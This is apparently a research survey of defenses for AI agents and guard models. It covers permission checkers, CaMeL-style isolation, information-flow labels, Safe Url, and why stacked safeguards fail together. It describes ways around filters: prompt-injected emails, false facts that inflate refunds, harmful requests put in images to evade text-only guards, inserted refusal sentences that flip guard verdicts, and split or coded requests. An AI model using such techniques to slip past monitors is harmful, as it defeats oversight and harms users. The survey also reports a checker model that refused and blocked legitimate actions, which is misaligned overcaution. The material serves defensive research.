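*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, found much higher miss rates on a different kind of task. It tested the automatic checkers in three coding agents on jobs such as deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54 percent of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, OpenAI Codex's approved 93 percent and Qwen Code's approved 80 percent. But for 132 of the 143 such actions, the rule that made them wrong appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. For instance, a user might ask for the removal of stale files from a range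 of tickets without saying that colleagues' files were off limits, which would give the checker little basis for protecting them.

Adding a sentence that stated the scope lowered the miss rates on the same actions to 8 percent for Claude Code, 20 percent for Qwen Code and 20 to 26 percent for Codex. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. These are probably best-case figures, because the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key and a real user would leave things out. Even with the scope stated, Codex approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorized, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

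Yang and colleagues also tried stronger checker models. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, entirely because Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when the checker returns no verdict. The refusals also raised the number of legitimate actions blocked in a separate set of tasks from 23 to 134, out of 224. A control outside the agent can therefore have its own hidden reliance on refusals. If an update made the checker answer these requests, the improvement could disappear without any change to the design.

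Auto mode now has some rules that a user's request cannot override. For example, the classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. This addresses the weakness in the phishing exercise, where the employee's message counted as permission. But the classifier still has to detect that a command would leak something, whereas a blocked network connection does not depend on detection. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

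### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Unlike the controls described so far, some designs change the agent itself so that text written by strangers cannot affect which actions it takes.

Willison proposed the first of these, the dual-model pattern, in the same 2023 article. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, stores the quarantined model's output under a label such as $VAR2, and the privileged model works only with the label. If an email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it cannot delete anything.

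An attacker can still change the values that the labels stand for. Suppose the privileged model needs Bob's address, and a malicious email gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The system then follows the correct plan but sends Bob's document to the attacker.

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by recording where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through a small task in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

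1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends a message with a fixed subject and text to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and tags the email as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns one value, which must have the form of an email address.
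4. The interpreter tags this address as untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy for the mail tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is on the user's trusted list, the message goes out. If it isn't, the system can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The program has no line that forwards anything, and the email cannot add one. It also cannot change the reminder's subject or text, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows in a formal version of a similar task. The attacker can only change the recipient, and step 5 is meant to catch that change.

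Bob's real address has the same tag as the attacker's. If Bob is not on the trusted list, the user gets an approval prompt for either address and has to notice when it is the wrong one. The CaMeL paper, in a passage Willison quotes, lists user fatigue among the system's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining policies.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a much older technique in which software attaches security labels to data and keeps them attached as the data moves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret. CaMeL records the sources of each value and who may read it.

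When software combines several values, the result takes the most cautious label among them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, order their integrity labels like this:

trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model's output

If a value *c* is computed from *a* and *b*, then label(*c*) = max(label(*a*), label(*b*)). A paragraph that combines the user's words with a sentence from a web page is therefore untrusted as a whole. A policy might block any payment whose recipient or amount has a label above "user". No model is involved in that decision, so more persuasive wording doesn't help an attacker.

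Strict isolation can make an agent much less useful. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested CaMeL on 90 office, software and marketplace tasks at Amazon. Averaged over five models, it cut the success rate of attacks from 17.0 to 1.3 percent. But in runs without an attack, agents using CaMeL completed only 13.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 95.3 percent for undefended agents. Some of the drop in successful attacks probably comes from runs that stopped before they could do harm.

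Earlier results were much more encouraging. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss of usefulness for FIDES, a related system, on the AgentDojo benchmark. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy partway through. In the Amazon tasks, by contrast, the agent has to take many amounts and other values from material it retrieves as it works, and CaMeL's policies for those tasks accepted important values only from trusted fields.

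Ordinary mishaps can also make a fixed plan fail. In one example from Xiang and colleagues, an agent must fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address. A useful agent would read the updated documentation and try again, but an agent with a fixed plan keeps failing at the same step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) observes that an agent with a fixed plan cannot do some tasks at all, because their steps are written in untrusted data. Christodorescu and colleagues add that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". Many browser agents have only clicks and keystrokes, and a security policy about clicks makes little sense.

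### Harm that isolation does not prevent

CaMeL treats the user's prompt as trusted. In the phishing exercise, the privileged model would have received the employee's pasted message as its task and could have written a program that reads the credentials and sends them off. A confidentiality label could still have stopped the program from sending them, but only if someone had restricted who may read the credentials and written a policy to enforce that restriction. Otherwise, only a refusal by the privileged model would have stopped it.

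False information is a more common problem. In one of the Amazon cases, a buyer complains about a damaged item, and the agent must settle the refund. The user has told it to take the amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The buyer submits evidence claiming that the authorized total is $1,074.99. An agent that accepts the buyer's figure still does its assigned task, with the expected tool and the correct recipient, but refunds too much.

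Zhang and colleagues found that defenses handled such attacks unevenly. One defense, which removes suspicious text before the model reads it, reduced the success rate to 2.4 percent for attacks that stated a goal, such as "issue a refund of $1,074.99", but only to 12.1 percent for attacks that falsely described the current situation. Progent, which restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, reduced the success rate only from 17.0 to 15.4 percent, because the harmful call usually used a tool that the task already needed.

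Labels can help with the refund if the policy requires the amount to come only from the order record. According to Xiang and colleagues, CaMeL's policy for money transfers on AgentDojo restricts the recipient but puts no integrity condition on the amount. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, an attacker can inflate the payment by planting a false price. Even a complete policy establishes only where a value came from, so it would still allow a wrong refund if the order record is wrong.

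An attacker can mislead the user without causing a tool call. In the dual-model pattern, the quarantined model reads the attacker's text and writes a summary, which the controller shows to the user. Willison warned in 2023 that the summary could include instructions to copy private data into a website. A policy on tools can't stop this, even when the plan runs correctly, so the only protections are the quarantined model's resistance to the attacker's text and the user's suspicion.

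Policies that check one call at a time also miss requirements about a whole task. A security team may require that its agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing, but no single call violates that rule. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs, and send it back for repair if some path through it breaks a rule. The check may reject safe programs because it only approximates loops.

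### Model judges with narrow inputs

If an agent may revise its plan, something has to decide whether each revision serves the user or an attacker. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that fixed rules cannot always decide this. In the billing example, a rule can detect that the address has changed but cannot easily tell whether the new one is relevant to the task.

They would let a language model decide but strictly limit its input. The model would receive a structured record of the plan and the proposed change, without the web page or error message that prompted the change. It would answer one narrow question, such as whether the change is malicious. Persuasive text planted by an attacker would never reach the model, although a name or address the attacker chose still might.

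Another of their proposals has a model write a small checking program for each step. For a question about a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept a number only from the revenue cell of the right table and ignore all prose on the page. Ordinary software then runs the check, so text on the page cannot change the check's rules.

These proposals come from a position paper without experiments, and the paper acknowledges that using a model as the judge rules out a complete guarantee. It aims to make low-effort attacks unlikely to work and serious ones take a lot of effort. Claude Code's classifier gives some idea of what to expect, since it also works without tool outputs. Its most common mistake was misreading what the user had agreed to, which hiding the attacker's text does not prevent. Results from Yang and colleagues also suggest that a judge needs a clear statement of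 what the user permits. When the user's wishes are truly ambiguous, Xiang's team recommends asking the user, preferably at the start of the task to reduce later interruptions.

### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks now look more like deceiving a person than hiding a command. Its example is an email about a company restructuring, with a request for the recipient's assistant to look up an employee's details and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50 percent of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

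OpenAI doubts that filters on incoming text can solve this, because a filter has to detect a lie to recognize such an email, often without the necessary context. The Amazon results support this view, since the defense that removes text performed worst on attacks that misstated facts.

OpenAI suggests treating the agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so other systems cap the refunds and flag suspicious messages. For an AI agent, OpenAI looks for a source combined with a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Following a link is a typical sink, because a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. A control called Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something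 it learned in the conversation. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

OpenAI's reasoning is close to Anthropic's on containment, but the two companies emphasize different layers. Anthropic advises developers to contain the agent's environment first and steer the model second. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because safety training makes the agent refuse, and it presents Safe Url as protection against the rest. CaMeL goes further than either because its guarantees do not depend on any refusal by the model that reads the attacker's text.

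Unlike many product descriptions, OpenAI's statement discloses that ChatGPT relies on refusals. Because of that reliance, Safe Url has faced relatively few of the known attacks, so their low success rate is weak evidence of how well it would work alone. OpenAI gives no miss rate for it. The confirmation request appears only rarely, so users may read it more carefully than the fiftieth approval prompt in a coding session. But Safe Url covers only information that leaves the conversation. If a planted email leads ChatGPT to give the user a false answer, Safe Url does not act, because nothing goes to a third party.

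## Filters that are credited with the model's own refusals

Guard models have the same measurement problem as Safe Url. When the main model refuses most attacks by itself, a filter next to it can look effective while stopping very little.

### Two sources of refusals

A guard model can sit before the main model, after it, or both. A guard before the main model reads the user's prompt. If it classifies the prompt as unsafe, the software returns a fixed refusal message and never queries the main model. Otherwise the prompt goes to the main model unchanged. A guard after the main model reads the response and withholds it if it looks harmful.

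A user may see a refusal because the guard model blocked the request or because the main model refused it. Tests of guard models usually report one number for the whole pipeline, such as the share of attacks that succeed, and readers tend to credit the guard with stopping every attack that failed.

A filter can seem much more effective than it is if the model is not also tested without it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on unsafe queries, with and without Meta's Llama Guard checking the responses. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 92.5 percent of the queries on its own and 94 percent with the guard, so someone who saw only the second figure could credit the guard with refusals the model would have made anyway. Across the six models, adding the guard changed the share of queries accepted by anywhere from a 4-point decrease to a 2-point increase.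 A filter that can only block should never increase acceptance, so some of these differences are probably noise.

### Counting the two sources separately

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two sources using responses that testers already store. When a guard in front of the model blocks a prompt, its fixed message replaces the model's answer, so no response can be both a block and a model refusal. They counted only exact matches with that message as blocks, because a search for similar wording would have picked up some of the model's own refusals. Another language model then judged which of the remaining responses were refusals. The calculation is simple:

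guard's share = guard blocks ÷ (guard blocks + model refusals)

The guard was WildGuard, an open model that reads only text. It protected two open models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests. In the text tests, the attack disguised them as code-completion exercises or formal logic problems. In the image test, the requests appeared undisguised in a picture.

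| What WildGuard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

A deployed guard can encounter either of the first two situations but not the last, because an attacker who disguises a request does not also send the original.

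When WildGuard screened the text the attacker had sent, it produced fewer than half of the refusals. It blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests but reduced attack success by only 9 to 20 percentage points compared with the same models without a guard. Many of the blocked requests would have failed anyway, because the model would have refused them or given a useless answer. A tester therefore still needs the unguarded baseline to find out how much harm the guard prevented, since the guard's share of refusals shows only which component issued them.

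Zhang, Guan and colleagues thought of this analysis after collecting their first data, so they registered predictions and checked them on 20 new sets of tests, and the predictions held. The study is small, with mostly one guard and two fairly small main models, and 41–45 percent is not an estimate for guards in general. But it shows that the share can change greatly while the guard, the main models and the harmful requests stay the same. Any team that runs its own guard can do the same count on its stored test results.

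### Why the text guard missed every image

Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent each harmful request twice without any disguise, once as text and once as a picture of that text. A fixed sentence sent with the picture asked the model to answer the question shown. WildGuard, which reads only text, blocked 100 of 100 requests sent as text and 0 of 100 sent as images. Llama Guard 3, which also reads only text, blocked 81 as text and 0 as images. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both text and images, blocked 99 of 100 in either form.

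The two text guards blocked no harmful requests in images, but Zhang, Guan and colleagues describe them as blind rather than inaccurate. To justify the distinction, they put 200 harmless requests into images, half ordinary and half worded to sound alarming. Neither guard blocked any of these, so each had now allowed all 300 image requests, harmful or not. In text, WildGuard distinguished harmful requests from ordinary harmless ones reasonably well. It blocked all the harmful requests and 13 of the 100 ordinary harmless ones.

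Neither guard accepts images, and the test program removed the picture before calling them, so they never received the request. Training them on more harmful text would not help. A guard that reads images does help, but one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL, also blocked 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless requests in images and 81 of the 100 alarming but harmless ones.

The effect of a guard's blindness to images depends on the main model. InternVL3 refuses most of these requests by itself, so attacks through images succeeded 8 percent of the time without a guard and 7 percent with WildGuard. With WildGuard, the system refused 91 out of 100 requests, but the guard contributed none of those refusals. With GuardReasoner-VL, it refused all 100, and the guard contributed 99. A tester who counted only total refusals might reasonably think the two guards were similar.

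Pixtral refuses far less often. Attacks on it through images succeeded 60 percent of the time without a guard, 59 percent with WildGuard and 2 percent with GuardReasoner-VL. If a company using WildGuard switched from InternVL3 to Pixtral, the success rate of attacks through images would rise from 7 to 59 percent with no change to the filter. This would be a clear case of hidden reliance if the company's documentation described WildGuard as a safeguard for the whole product.

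### Test code that removes the disguise

The 99 percent result comes from an easy mistake in testing a guard. A benchmark needs both the original harmful request, to score the answer, and the disguised version that the attacker sends. If the test program gives the guard the original, the harmful request is much easier to detect than it would be in use. This mistake made WildGuard appear to cut attack success by 38 to 59 points instead of 9 to 20.

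The effect can be even larger for more complicated defenses. ECSO, a defense for models that accept images, asks the main model whether its own answer is harmful. If so, the model describes the image in words and answers again without seeing it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO seemed to reduce the success of code-disguised attacks by 63 points when it could read the original request. When it read what the attacker sent, the reduction was 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

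Zhang, Guan and colleagues had predicted that the advantage would come mainly from the harmfulness check, because ECSO makes its decision there. But when they tested each step separately on InternVL3 and Pixtral, giving the original request to the harmfulness check made no significant difference. For the code-disguised attacks, most of the effect came from the last step, where the model writes its new answer. The test had replaced the attack with the plain request at that step, and a model trained to refuse is much more likely to turn down a plain request. ECSO was therefore credited with the model's response to a prompt that no attacker had sent.

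Even careful programmers can make this mistake by copying ECSO's reference code faithfully into a new test. The code builds every step from a single prompt field, so it can't record that the original and disguised requests differ. Zhang, Guan and colleagues also read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. One of the programs keeps the two versions in separate fields and documents what each is for, while the benchmark stores them side by side without marking which is which. The researchers found no published result that this mistake had inflated, so the only demonstrated case is their own.

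### Refusal phrases as a sign of safety

A guard that checks the main model's output has a different problem, because the main model's safety training has shaped the text it reads. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) examines two datasets that developers use to train such guards. In WildGuardMix, about half of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

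This pattern probably comes from how developers make the training data. They often collect safe responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it. A guard can then do well in training by treating refusal wording as a sign of a safe response, while making little use of the rest of the text.

Feng and colleagues tested this on nine guards from six families. They took responses labeled as harmful and inserted a short sentence refusing the request, leaving all the harmful content in place. They tried three refusal sentences and, for comparison, three control sentences, one of which was a fact about a capital city. The table gives the percentage of 282 harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences, placed at the start, changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

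| Guard | Refusal sentence | Control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

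WildGuard had caught 67 percent of these responses before the change, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. On a second benchmark, putting the sentence at the end of the response flipped 59 percent of its verdicts on harmful responses. More complete refusals had a stronger effect, and a fragment that mentioned the request without declining it had no effect. This suggests that the guard responds to the refusal itself and not just to extra words.

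The two Nemotron guards were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. Their training data includes 5,200 additional safe responses, many of which offer an alternative, explain the danger or change the subject instead of flatly refusing. The guards differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that the additional data explains the result. The developers have not disclosed what the training data for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard looked like.

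The shortcut weakens the guard when the main model has only partly refused. Such cases are fairly common. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues disguised requests as code, their judges marked 11 to 15 of every 100 responses as both a refusal and harmful. A guard behind the model ought to catch these, but one that has learned the shortcut may classify the whole response as safe because it contains a refusal. An attacker who can influence the wording of the response could also exploit the shortcut. Feng and colleagues inserted their sentences artificially, so the size of the effect on responses that naturally mix refusal and harmful content is uncertain.

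Language models that grade safety tests may have a similar weakness. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether apologies sway these graders, reasoning that models often apologize when they refuse, so apologies correlate strongly with safety. A grader swayed by an apology could count a harmful answer that contains one as a successful defense.

Feng and colleagues propose a repair that does not require retraining the guard. For each guard, they identified the internal components most involved in the shortcut, using up to 300 examples in which a refusal sentence had changed the verdict. They then permanently switched off those components, which made up between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of those considered. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on unmodified responses. The guards could still recognize real refusals.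 The repair also worked on other datasets and when the refusal sentence appeared in the middle or at the end of the response. It was less successful for GuardReasoner 1B, which still changed its verdict in 11.7 percent of cases. The main tests used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so they provide little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who tries new wording.

### Filters that catch what the model would refuse anyway

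A guard can duplicate the main model's refusals even if it never reads the model's responses. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. The main model, Gemma 4 31B, answered only 12 of the blunt requests but 340 of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 percent of the blunt requests, which the model rarely answered anyway, but only 15 percent of the indirect ones.

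Even among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26 percent of those that Gemma refused and only 4 percent of those that Gemma answered. Of the four text guards in the study, gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest gap, flagging 63 percent of refused requests and 55 percent of answered ones. Karne argues that testers should measure a guard on the requests the main model would answer, because catching requests the model would refuse adds nothing. The miss rate on answered requests is the second factor in the formula from the first section, P(controls miss | model complies). For Llama Guard 3 on indirect requests, it was about 96 percent.

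Some developers build monitors that read the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They hope the activations will reveal that a request is harmful even when the model complies. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested such monitors on 15 open models. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44 percent of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32 percent at the same rate of false alarms.

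The gain is less useful than it looks because these monitors were mostly detecting each model's decision to refuse. When only one of two models refused a prompt, each monitor's verdict tended to match the decision of the model it was reading. Part of the gain also came from refusals in unusual wording that the test's list of refusal phrases had missed. Monitors that read the activations earlier, at the end of the user's instruction, were more independent of the refusal decision, but they caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. A backup is meant to catch harmful requests that the model shows no tendency to refuse, and a monitor that follows the refusal decision cannot do this.

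### Anthropic's comparison with an unguarded model

Filters can add a lot of protection beyond the model's own refusals. Anthropic measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes two classifiers that guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reads the prompt, and the other scores the response as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content.

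The harmful and harmless training responses both came from a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, so it refused less often. Anthropic also filtered out any accidental refusals. This should make the classifiers less likely to learn that refusal wording is safe, although Feng and colleagues did not test these classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues tested several configurations with a sample of prompts that paid testers had written to attack the guarded system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from the helpful-only model.

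| Configuration | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse, no classifiers | about 14% |
| Model trained to refuse, with the input classifier | 2% |
| Model trained to refuse, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training lowered the attack success rate on these prompts by about 2 percentage points, and the classifiers lowered it by another 13.5. The classifiers missed about 4 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (roughly 0.5 of every 14). If that miss rate stayed the same without refusal training, attack success would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.6 percent, so this design would hardly depend on refusals. Testing both classifiers with the helpful-only model would check this directly, but the comparison does not include that test.

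The 2-point benefit from refusal training in this test may not hold elsewhere. The testers had already disguised their requests to get past the safeguards, often changing the question so much that even the helpful-only model gave no useful answer. The classifiers were also far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on new automated attacks. They kept only attacks that had worked on the helpful-only model, so the classifiers got no credit for stopping prompts that would have failed anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 percent of the attacks by itself and more than 95 percent with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7 percent. This comparison is much stronger evidence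 for a filter than a high refusal rate measured only on the guarded model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic later found in testing these classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language, which a classifier that saw only the response could miss. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the response together with the prompt.

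The first stage of the production version uses little compute and checks Claude's activations during every exchange. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the scores from both stages. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. None of their attacks worked on all eight.

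The first stage keeps reading Claude's activations while Claude writes the response, so it can use more information than Claude's initial decision to refuse or answer. This makes it less open to the objection from Mishra and colleagues, even though it reads the activations of the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues also excluded refusals when they counted harmful responses in their tests of this stage. In those tests, about 1.4 percent of attacks got past it.

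It is harder to say how much the classifiers themselves have improved. Testers found 0.019 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts against the older design and 0.005 against the production version. The two systems protected different Claude models, so better refusals could explain some of the difference. In a similar comparison of two earlier systems, Cunningham and colleagues consider the main model's effect small because the 2025 work had found that the classifiers mattered most. The lower rate also comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.03 per thousand, above the older system's figure.

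The reduction in computation is much clearer, at about 40-fold compared with the first exchange classifier. The testing program may also miss attacks that a determined expert could find. No participant in the program found an attack on an intermediate version that worked on every question, but expert testers outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

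## Why stacked layers fail together

A team that adds a guard model to a model that refuses usually estimates the combined failure rate by multiplying the layers' individual failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, two layers that each miss 10 percent of harmful cases would together miss 1 percent. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten would fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they all failed under exactly the same conditions.

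*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites security work that recommends stacking defenses because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no earlier measurement of this correlation for any pair of language model safeguards.

### The exact formula for two layers

Suppose two layers receive the same harmful cases and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. Then:

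joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation. If each layer scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A layer with miss rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

For two layers that each miss 10 percent, the square root is 0.09, which gives these joint miss rates:

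| ρ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

At ρ = 0.4, 46 percent of the cases that get past one layer also get past the other. A guard that caught 90 percent of harmful cases in its own test would catch only 54 percent of the cases the model failed to refuse. The guard would still be worth having, since it would cut the miss rate from 10 to 4.6 percent, but the team expected 1 percent.

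Correlation increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the individual layers are better. If two layers each miss 1 percent and fail independently, their joint miss rate is 0.01 percent. At a correlation of ρ = 0.4, it is about 0.41 percent, roughly 40 times higher.

ρ can be low even when one layer adds no protection, because ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one layer misses 1 percent of cases and the second misses 50 percent, including everything the first misses. The second layer then adds nothing, yet ρ is only about 0.1.

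Karne's results for indirect requests, described in the previous section, give a rough estimate of ρ for a refusal layer and a guard. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests. Llama Guard 3 missed about 96 percent of the requests Gemma answered and 74 percent of those it refused, so ρ is about 0.3. About 50 percent of the requests got past both layers, compared with the 45 percent expected if the layers failed independently. The increase is small because each layer missed so many requests on its own. For two strong layers, the same ρ would raise the joint miss rate by a much larger factor.

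The formula assumes that both layers judge the same input. In a deployed product, one layer may rewrite the prompt or add instructions to it, so the next layer judges different text.

### A component that both layers depend on

The simplest reason layers fail together is that they share a part. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

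Reliability engineers often describe this risk with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backups. If each of N components fails with probability q, the probability that all of them fail is roughly:

βq + ((1 − β)q)ᴺ

If ten components each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures have no common cause, all ten fail together with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If 1 percent of failures have a common cause, that probability rises to about 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of it comes from common-cause failures (the term βq), so an eleventh component would hardly reduce it.

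A product that combined WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, the text-only guards from the previous section, would be an extreme example, because both guards would miss every harmful request sent as an image.

Most overlaps between layers are less obvious. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI components may share: training data, the base model, the training procedure and its vendor, the harness and prompts, the checking method, and the standard they check against. Buying the components from different vendors removes only part of this overlap, because vendors train on much of the same public text. A flaw in a shared harness can expose every component to the same injected instruction, and inputs optimized to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure.

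Static analyzers and proof checkers do not share a language model's blind spots, although each covers only certain kinds of flaw. Ghanem's broader claim is that AI systems that write, defend and test software will fail together. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured all three roles at once.

### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers that share no parts can also fail together if some cases are hard for all of them. Knight and Leveson demonstrated this in 1986 with ordinary programs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

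Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. In a questionnaire, the programmers had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents wrote 69 programs using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

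Redundancy still greatly reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained such results mathematically in 1985. In their model, which Ghanem applies to an AI that writes code and another that checks it, every case has its own difficulty. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that two layers miss case x, and suppose that on any single case they miss independently. Over all cases:

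joint miss rate = (average of a × average of b) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. Suppose a tenth of all attacks are hard, and each layer misses 67 percent of the hard ones and 3.7 percent of the rest. Each layer's overall miss rate is then 10 percent. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.67² + 0.9 × 0.037², or about 4.6 percent. This matches the earlier example with ρ = 0.4, although neither layer influences the other.

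The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can do better than independent ones. In the example above, suppose the tenth that is hard for each layer is easy for the other. The joint miss rate then falls to about 0.6 percent, below the 1 percent expected from multiplying the two layers' miss rates. This is the best argument for combining a fixed rule, which rewording can defeat, with a model, which persuasion can defeat.

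A designer still has to measure whether a particular pair works this way. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom. For example, a test with 1,000 attacks cannot confirm a joint miss rate of one in a million.

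### An attacker who looks for the overlap

Reliability models usually assume that cases arrive in a fixed, possibly unknown, mix, but an attacker chooses the cases. As Alotaibi and Ahmed observe, an attacker who can see what the layers share will choose inputs accordingly, so the correlation between the layers' failures varies from one attacker to another.

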